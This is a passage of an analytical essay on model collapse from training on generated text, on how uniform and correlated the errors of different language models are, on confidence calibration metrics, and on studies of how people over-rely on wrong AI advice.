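### Which kinds of collapse are realistic

Whether developers meet the conditions for collapse depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions, which fall roughly into three groups.

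Some definitions of model collapse concern the average error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit over successive generations. Others concern the distribution of the model's output: variety shrinks towards zero, separate groups in the data disappear or merge, rare content disappears, or things appear that don't exist in the real data. The remaining definition, which Dohmatob and colleagues study, is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

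These differences can lead people to opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment with generated faces, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the leading developers use more computing power for each new model, train on larger datasets, and try to improve the quality of their data. The researchers therefore give less weight to experiments that delete all earlier data, and conclude that ordinary development practices can avoid several of the catastrophic outcomes. They still take the loss of rare content seriously.

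I think this is the right distinction, although the evidence behind it is less independent than it might seem.

Schaeffer and Kazdan, for instance, also worked together on the fixed-budget study, and Schaeffer worked on the accumulation study. Outside researchers also cannot check the leading developers' data. Still, those developers would have to discard valuable data they already own to replace all their human text with generated text, and there is no sign that they do.

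The first premise is therefore doubtful for the largest models if collapse means a severe overall decline. It is more plausible if collapse means a gradual loss of rare content, because keeping old data doesn't fully prevent new data from diluting it. It is also more plausible for small organisations, like the clinic that retrains a model on its own recent records.

### Training on other models' output

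Most experiments train a model on its own output, but the web contains text from many models. Vu and colleagues studied several developers training on a pool of all their models' output, along with some of their original data. They found that training this way can teach a model things missing from its own training data, but can also make the models perform more alike on the tasks they share.

Suppose one company trains its model on a private collection of mathematics problems. The model's solutions appear online, and a competitor's model trained on them learns methods that were missing from its earlier training data. This benefit can't occur in a loop with only one model.

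Mistakes can spread in the same way. If four models make independent errors of similar size, averaging their estimates reduces the expected squared error to a quarter. But Vu and colleagues point out that developers' training sets overlap substantially, so their models may share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove. A mixed supply of generated text is therefore probably safer than one model's output, but less safe than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

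### Choosing and checking synthetic data

The way developers produce synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* studied a single round of large-scale training and found that mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of existing documents could make training considerably faster without worsening performance at foreseeable scales. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made performance worse, especially when training data was limited. This makes sense because a rephrased document can keep the original's facts, including rare ones, while a textbook written from scratch can only contain what its model produces.

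Developers can also check generated text before training on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that such checks are necessary for training on large amounts of synthetic data and can prevent collapse. Amin et al. (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, found that focusing labelling on the hardest examples improved performance.

Verification works best when there is a reliable test. A developer can run a computer program to see whether it works, but has no equally simple way to check a sentence about a rare disease. A poor check may speed up the loss of rare facts. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of true statements about common subjects but 30% of those about rare ones, perhaps because they look unusual. If each model trains only on statements from its predecessor that passed the check, rare subjects fall from 1% of the true statements to about 0.2% in five rounds.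 The remaining statements could all be correct, so a test of accuracy wouldn't detect the problem.

### What rising benchmark scores can tell us

Leading models' scores on public tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning have continued to rise through 2026. This is strong evidence that generated text on the web isn't causing a severe overall collapse in these models.

The scores can't show that generated text does no harm, because developers changed many other things at the same time. If more computing power adds ten points to a model's score and poor generated text removes two, the score still rises by eight. To measure the harm, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the generated text and one with an equal amount of human text. This would be very expensive for a leading model.

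Overall scores are even less informative about rare facts, because a model can lose those facts with little change in its average. Developers can also check synthetic data most easily in mathematics and programming, so progress there may not carry over to obscure facts.

A higher score also doesn't mean that a model expresses less confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an older model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives 40 of its 200 wrong answers with at least 90% confidence. A newer model answers 900 correctly but gives 60 of its 100 wrong answers with that much confidence. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the number of confident mistakes users see has also risen, from 40 to 60.

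## Uniform answers, and why agreement between models can mislead

Someone who doubts an AI system's answer can ask again, or ask another company's system. This check is useful only if the answers could have differed. The second premise of the safety argument is that training on generated text makes outputs uniform, which could make a wrong answer look confirmed.

### What uniformity means and how to measure it

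A model is uniform if it gives much the same answer each time it is asked a question. Several models are uniform if they give the same answer as each other. A body of text, such as the web or a hospital's records, becomes more uniform as it covers fewer distinct claims, even if the wording stays varied. One form can occur without the others. For example, three models could each repeat the same answer every time but disagree with one another.

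The simplest measures count words. The *type-token ratio* is

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

and *distinct-n* does the same for sequences of n words. "The lungs are clear, the heart is normal" has seven different words out of eight, so its type-token ratio is 0.875. Its seven two-word sequences all differ, so distinct-2 is 1. Both measures tend to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so researchers should compare samples of equal length.

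Counting words is a poor way to measure content. The Granite model's strings of punctuation scored close to 1, and in a study by He and colleagues, the vocabulary of clinical notes grew while their content degraded.

To measure variety of content, a researcher can group the answers that mean the same thing and convert the entropy of the groups into an effective number of answers:

$$e^H = \exp\left(-\sum_c p_c \log p_c\right)$$

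Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers a question about a fever ten times and names influenza eight times, pneumonia once and malaria once. It has given three diagnoses, but the effective number of diagnoses is 1.9. The result depends on the grouping, since someone has to decide whether "flu" and "a viral infection" count as the same answer.

The *Vendi score* avoids grouping. Software rates the similarity of every pair of answers, usually from 0 to 1, and puts the ratings in a table K with n rows and n columns. The score is

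$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where the λ values are the eigenvalues of K/n, which show how the variety divides among independent directions. The score is 1 if all n answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5.

With several models, one can compute the effective number for each model and for all their answers pooled. If three models each divide their answers evenly among three diagnoses, the pooled number is 3 when all the models give the same three diagnoses and 9 when no two models share a diagnosis.

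A body of text needs a list of claims that someone drew up beforehand, such as the known side effects of a drug:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed claims that appear in the text}}{\text{all claims on the list}}$$

Coverage is the better measure for detecting loss of the tail, because entropy hardly changes when rare claims disappear.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on questions that have many good answers. They extracted 26,070 such questions from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 that people had checked. Each model answered each of these 100 questions 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

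The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared these embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and both models used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise an iPhone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

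To interpret a similarity of 0.8, one needs to know how similar two answers to the same question normally are when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues report 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions, but only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to compare answers that responded to one question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Answers to the same question in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

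We also don't know whether people would do any better, since the river is a very old metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and did not use them.

### Why the finding is not evidence of model collapse

Model collapse is a change across generations of models, but Jiang and colleagues did not compare models with their predecessors or with versions trained without generated text. They mention contamination from synthetic data and shared sources of training data as possible causes, but do not determine which is responsible.

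Post-training narrowing could produce the same result without any recursion. In one common form of preference training, the developer rewards highly rated answers and penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities. The ideal outcome is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where r(y) is the rating of answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model chooses the river metaphor 40% of the time, and raters score it one point higher than every alternative. With β at 0.5, its share rises to 83%. If raters scored all the metaphors equally, the shares would stay the same.

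In practice the ratings often come from a *reward model*, software that predicts human ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and found that reward models matched them less well among answers of similar quality. A reward model that scores one of several equally good answers too highly would narrow the chatbot's range of answers without improving them. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, though, because correlations usually fall when answers barely differ in quality.

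There is also some direct evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites Wu et al. (2024), who found that a model's code varied less than the code in its training data. The drop in variety was larger in models that had been through preference training.

Narrowing of this kind may be easier to reverse than collapse, because a model that favours one answer can still give others, whereas a better prompt can't recover a rare fact the model has lost. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings of the prompt on 15 models, such as asking for the work of a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly, and about twice as many answers could not be classified.

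### What happens when several models share their output

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, directly tested what happens when groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models are repeatedly trained on text their own group generated. They divided a sample of WikiText-2 equally among identical copies of one model and trained each copy on its own part. The models then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. Hodel and West pooled this output, shuffled it and divided it among the models as the next round's training data. They ran ten rounds with OPT-125m and repeated the experiment with GPT-2.

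The single model predicted human Wikipedia text best at first but deteriorated quickly. Groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over the ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but then improved. When Hodel and West used a larger version of OPT, with 350 million parameters, the group of 16 did best over the ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text narrowed the gaps between groups but hardly changed which group size was best.

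The "diversity" in the title is the number of models, which the researchers set. They measured perplexity, so the results don't show how many facts or ideas the larger groups preserved. Splitting the data also gives each model less generated text to train on per round, which could limit the damage by itself. Hodel and West agree that this contributes, but their further checks suggest it can't explain the whole difference.

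Models can also converge without retraining. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a shared collection of 20 posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, every model read a random half of the collection, wrote one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's prospects and added one of them to the collection. After 60 rounds, about 90% of the posts were generated. The distance between the models' average answers had fallen from over 20 to around 5, and each model's own answers varied less. The experiment covered only one question, but chatbots that search the web could influence each other in the same way.

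### When agreement looks like confirmation

Suppose three systems each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of questions, but this rises to 10% if their errors are fully correlated.

For cases in between, we can assume that the systems behave as one system on a fraction ρ of questions and independently on the rest. The correlation between any two systems' errors is then ρ, and the chance that all three are wrong is

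$$0.1\rho + 0.001(1-\rho)$$

| Error correlation | All three wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.56 | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the systems' errors were independent, about one unanimous answer in 700 would be wrong, but with a correlation of 0.56 it is about one in 16. A single system is wrong one time in ten, so agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

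People tend to trust agreement even when it doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from a system that combined different kinds of data. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the different kinds of data pointed to the same answer, but participants followed it more when the data agreed. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that agreement among several AI agents influenced people more on factual questions than on matters of preference.

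In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, each right 70% of the time. Three advisors improved accuracy compared with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisors largely agreed, people relied on them too much, while a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. The advisors were simple decision trees with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the study is evidence about how people respond to agreement, not how often chatbots agree.

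Following the consensus can also be sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions changed their answers more readily when two AI agents agreed, and they were more accurate in those cases. Whether following the consensus helps or harms depends largely on how often the systems make the same mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349, on multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But more accurate models shared more errors, even after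 the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

This also weakens automated checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as with independent errors. The researchers convert this into an effective number of judges:

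$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this gives 1.4.

Using judges from different companies didn't reduce shared errors much. Across a wider set of six leading models, the error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between judges from the same company. The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower (0.07), but the small models were less accurate. A majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

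Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every leading model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the average correlation among the six models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. To check whether preference training was responsible, they also applied one such method to three small models. The error correlation fell by 0.02, so this training did not reproduce the pattern.

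Figures for other tasks are similar or higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation between forecasters' errors is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

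Some pairs of models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers deviated from the intended ones on 62 tasks. Eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. A user therefore can't tell whether two systems are independent without testing them on the kind of question at hand.

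None of these studies traces the shared errors to generated training text. Models could share the errors because they learned from the same web pages written by people.

### Questions with one right answer

Uniform answers are desirable when a question has one right answer and the models give it, as with the capital of France. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, so overall agreement tends to rise as models improve. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

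Even when a question has only one right answer, models can agree on a wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Complete consensus on a wrong answer seems to be much rarer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them missed. All 37 chose the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 did so on six more. A user who consults only two or three systems will see them agree on a wrong answer much more often.

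Many practical questions have several right answers, so matching answers can mislead even when none of them is wrong. Suppose a patient asks three chatbots what could be causing a persistent cough, and all three suggest asthma, acid reflux and mucus from the nose. These are all common causes, but some blood pressure tablets can also cause a cough. A patient who takes them may conclude from the three matching lists that there is nothing else to check.

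## What a confident error is, and when it misleads a user

The patient with three matching lists took their agreement as a sign of certainty. A single answer can look certain too. Two premises of the safety argument, that false answers remain confident and that users don't notice them, depend on how researchers measure that certainty.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model answers "Sydney" (it is Canberra). The four readings of its confidence might look like this, with invented figures:

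| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 55% |
| Agreement across repeated samples | 7 out of 10 |
| Number stated on request | 95% |
| Wording | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |

A user who sees only the text of this answer has no reason to doubt it, although a researcher who looked at its probability would call it little better than a guess.

Answer probability is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where a researcher takes the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to 1. In free text, the probability is split among "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and other wordings of the same answer, so a low probability for any one wording may not indicate doubt. A researcher can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the word "True". But Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating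 Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, note that models tend to affirm any answer they are shown, which inflates this number.

To measure agreement, a researcher asks a model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and takes the share of the largest group. High agreement can mislead, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. A model that has lost variety will also give more consistent answers, so measured agreement can rise without any gain in knowledge. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports an example of consistency without accuracy, although it concerns predictions about learners and not the model's own answers. GPT-4.1's predictions of learners' success correlated at about 0.77 between repeated runs, but they were too high by 33 to 47 percentage points on average and barely distinguished successes from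 failures.

A model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that developers do not explicitly train models to make a phrase like "Confidence: 80%" accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Wording is the sign of a model's confidence that users normally see, and the hardest to turn into a number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses human readers' average ratings for 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) instead has another language model estimate how likely a reader would think the statement is. Either method produces a single number, but people differ widely in how much certainty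 they take from the same words, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) acknowledges.

Researchers don't agree on which measure of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes one study that favoured stated confidence over sampled probabilities, another that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favoured agreement over stated confidence. It shows that the ranking of these measures can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. A claim that a model "became more confident" therefore means little unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

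### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

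Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, and conf_m and acc_m are the bin's average confidence and accuracy.

For example, suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 510 (85%) are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 290 (72.5%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 12.5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.11. The model's average confidence (81%) is still close to its overall accuracy (80%), because overconfidence in the first group offsets underconfidence in the second. ECE includes both gaps but doesn't show their direction, so someone worried about misleading answers has to look at the high-confidence bins separately.

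*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

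Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Another model might give all its right answers 99% confidence and all its wrong ones 95%. Its AUROC is 1, so someone who knew the pattern could remove every error, but a user who read the percentages as the chance of being right would trust all the answers.

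Hedna and colleagues used ECE to compare measures of confidence within one small open model, Llama 3.2-3B, on 2,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.170. The raw probability of "True" did little better, at 0.161, but when they compared that probability with the values for alternative answers and rescaled the result, the ECE fell to 0.065. The model's output therefore contained a much better signal than its stated confidence, though extracting it took five extra checks per question.

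### Rescaling confidence with one number

Temperature, the setting that makes generated text more or less varied, can also correct confidence after training. If z is the raw score of each possible answer and T is the temperature, the probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A developer chooses T by trying values on questions with known answers and keeping the one that gives the best match. With two possible answers, setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% confidence becomes 75%. Likewise, 99% confidence becomes 91%.

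Rescaling a model's confidence with a temperature T doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, AUROC also stays the same because every answer keeps its place in the confidence ranking, but with more options some answers can change places. Rescaling can greatly change the number of answers above a fixed confidence threshold. With two options and T = 2, an answer needs an original confidence of at least 98.8% to stay above 90%.

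General overconfidence is easier to repair than poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. If a new model's confidence is too high everywhere, adjusting a single number, the temperature, can fix most of the problem, provided someone notices and has reliable answers to fit it on. If the model gives its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones, no temperature can separate them. The right temperature also varies between models. For their self-check scores, Hedna and colleagues used 0.7 with one Llama model and 3.0 with another, so a developer should refit the temperature after every retraining.

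### Two rates of confident error

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, define an overconfident error as a wrong answer whose confidence is at or above a chosen threshold. They set the threshold at 50%, although few people would call a 55% answer confident. A study with a 90% threshold could reach quite different conclusions about the same model.

Once there is a threshold t, there are two rates to measure. The *joint rate* is the share of all questions that get a confident wrong answer:

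$$J(t) = P(\text{wrong and } C \ge t)$$

The *conditional rate* is the share of confident answers that are wrong:

$$R(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid C \ge t) = \frac{J(t)}{P(C \ge t)}$$

Consider two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 570 | 710 |
| Confident and wrong | 30 | 90 |
| Not confident and right | 230 | 90 |
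| Not confident and wrong | 170 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Joint rate | 3% | 9% |
| Conditional rate | 5% | 11.25% |

Model A is confident on 600 questions and wrong on 30 of them, so its joint rate is 30/1,000 and its conditional rate is 30/600. Model B is confident on 800 and wrong on 90 of them. If B replaced A, the number of confident errors would triple and each confident answer would be more than twice as likely to be wrong, but measured accuracy would not change. Discrimination would also get worse, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.72 if we treat confidence as either high or low.

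The two rates can also move in opposite directions. A model that was confident on 800 questions and wrong on 36 of them would have a conditional rate of 4.5%, lower than A's, and a joint rate of 4.5% × 0.8 = 3.6%, higher than A's. Its confident answers would be more likely to be correct, but people would see more confident errors because it gives more confident answers. The joint rate is more useful for estimating total harm, and the conditional rate for deciding whether to believe a particular confident answer.

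### When the model declines to answer

A reply of "I don't know" doesn't fit in the table because it is neither right nor wrong. The way researchers count such replies can reverse a result.

Suppose a new version of Model B declines 500 of the 1,000 questions and gives 50 confident wrong answers to the rest. Its joint rate falls from 9% to 5% when measured per question asked, but appears to rise from 9% to 10% when measured per answer given. The joint rate should keep every question in the denominator, because users asked them all. Researchers also need to report how often the model declined, because a model that declines every question makes no confident errors but is useless.

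It can also be unclear whether a model has declined to answer. "I don't know of a treatment" is an admission of ignorance, but "there is no known treatment" is a claim about the world, and dangerous if false. "Possibly malaria" is somewhere in between. People's answers can be just as hard to classify. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, counted blanks, random typing and explicit admissions of ignorance as declining, but treated a tentative "green?" as an answer. They sorted the responses by hand and had planned to check the results with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both models proved unreliable, so people may need to check automatic counts of refusals.

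A collapsed model that declined more often would be less useful but not more misleading.

### Whether the confidence reaches the reader

A confident error misleads a user only if the user perceives the confidence and relies on the answer. Chatbots don't usually display their answer probabilities, so a change in those probabilities may not affect users.

If users of Models A and B can see which answers are confident, follow those and look up the rest, A misleads them 30 times in 1,000 questions and B misleads them 90 times. If every answer reads the same and users follow them all, each model misleads them 200 times, because every error looks confident to them, whatever probability the model gave it. A rise in the confident-error rate therefore does the most damage where people or software use confidence to decide what to check. For example, if a hospital sent only low-confidence reports to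 a radiologist, switching from A to B would halve the radiologist's extra work, from 400 reports to 200, but let through three times as many errors.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of a model's confidence gets through to readers. In the main experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also read the models' own probabilities, which participants never saw. With the models' ordinary explanations, discrimination (AUROC) was:

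| Model | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, which may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to easier questions might reasonably have expected more.

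Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The researchers did not consider this difference meaningful. A model could therefore become more persuasive by writing longer explanations, with no change in its probabilities.

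When the researchers had the models begin their responses with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", readers adjusted their estimates to match. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved when the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability. The researchers selected these cases from existing responses and did not test a working system, but the result suggests that people can use an accurate signal of confidence.

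But their decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better, so they could learn from a warning only that an answer was doubtful. A warning is more useful to someone who can ask a specialist or look up the answer. Steyvers and colleagues did not test experts, although participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were no better at estimating the model's accuracy.

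### What people do with wrong advice

Marcoccia and colleagues studied reliance more directly, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model whose name they never saw. The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong.

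In the first experiment, participants without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with access declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

Three more experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

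| Experiment | Declined, no AI → AI | Correct, no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice), no payment for accuracy | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice), payment | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

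In the pooled results for groups that weren't paid for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. This is the best-known result, but it depends heavily on how accurate the advice was. By the study's answer key, one of the 18 recorded answers was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was partly right (white shirts, but with blue trim instead of red). A participant who copied everything would have scored about 6%, or 11% if "white" counted. The actual scores were close to that, so participants seem to have copied most of what they saw. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have made them far more accurate than working alone. The fall to 9% therefore doesn't measure how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use.

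The drop in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but I don't think it shows that participants were unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had little way of knowing that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, apart from one that all three missed, so someone with experience of good chatbots had some reason to trust the advice. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right.

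The experiments show that people failed to detect errors from the answers themselves. In Study 2, average confidence without payment rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100 when people used AI, but only 10% of the answers with AI were correct. Some of the rise could be because fewer people declined to answer, since those who declined presumably rated their confidence low. But even if everyone who declined without AI had rated theirs zero, the people who did answer without AI would have averaged only about 36.

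Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and gave more correct answers when AI was available. Under this payment rule, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants in Study 4 would still have lost money over the six questions, an average of about 39 cents with AI and about 4 cents without it. Larger stakes might have a stronger effect, and the study covers only film trivia. The study had not been peer reviewed when IBM interviewed Capraro, one of the researchers, for *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*.

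Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether the AI was right. Participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. People usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, so they may defer more to AI than to a human advisor. None of these experiments used models trained recursively on generated text, but readers who can't spot an ordinary model's errors would probably miss similar-looking errors from a collapsed one.

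An organisation could catch confident errors that its users miss, but only if it measures confidence as well as accuracy. Hedna and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, in which 95.4% measured accuracy and 1.2% measured calibration. A hospital that measured only accuracy would give Models A and B the same score.

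## Experiments on whether recursive training raises confident errors

Researchers can miss a rise in confident errors because most studies of model collapse track perplexity or variety, which reveal little about whether a wrong answer looks certain. The few experiments that measure both accuracy and confidence found different amounts of forgetting. In the most careful one, confidence changed but accuracy barely did.

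### Knowledge collapse in a small Gemma model

Keisha and colleagues ran the main experiment on *knowledge collapse*, the claimed stage in which a model loses facts but keeps its fluency and format. They started with Gemma 3 1B IT, a one-billion-parameter Google model already trained to follow instructions, and 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each. In each generation, the previous model's continuations replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages, and the new model made half a pass through the resulting set. The researchers then asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

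They divide the decline into three stages. At first the model keeps its accuracy. Then accuracy falls while the answers stay short and well formed, a stage they call knowledge collapse. Finally, the model stops following instructions, its accuracy drops to 28% or less (guessing among four options gives 25%), and its text becomes incoherent. With 25% synthetic text, knowledge collapse began late in a run of about 15 generations. With 50% it began around the middle, and with 100% it began early and was soon followed by incoherence.

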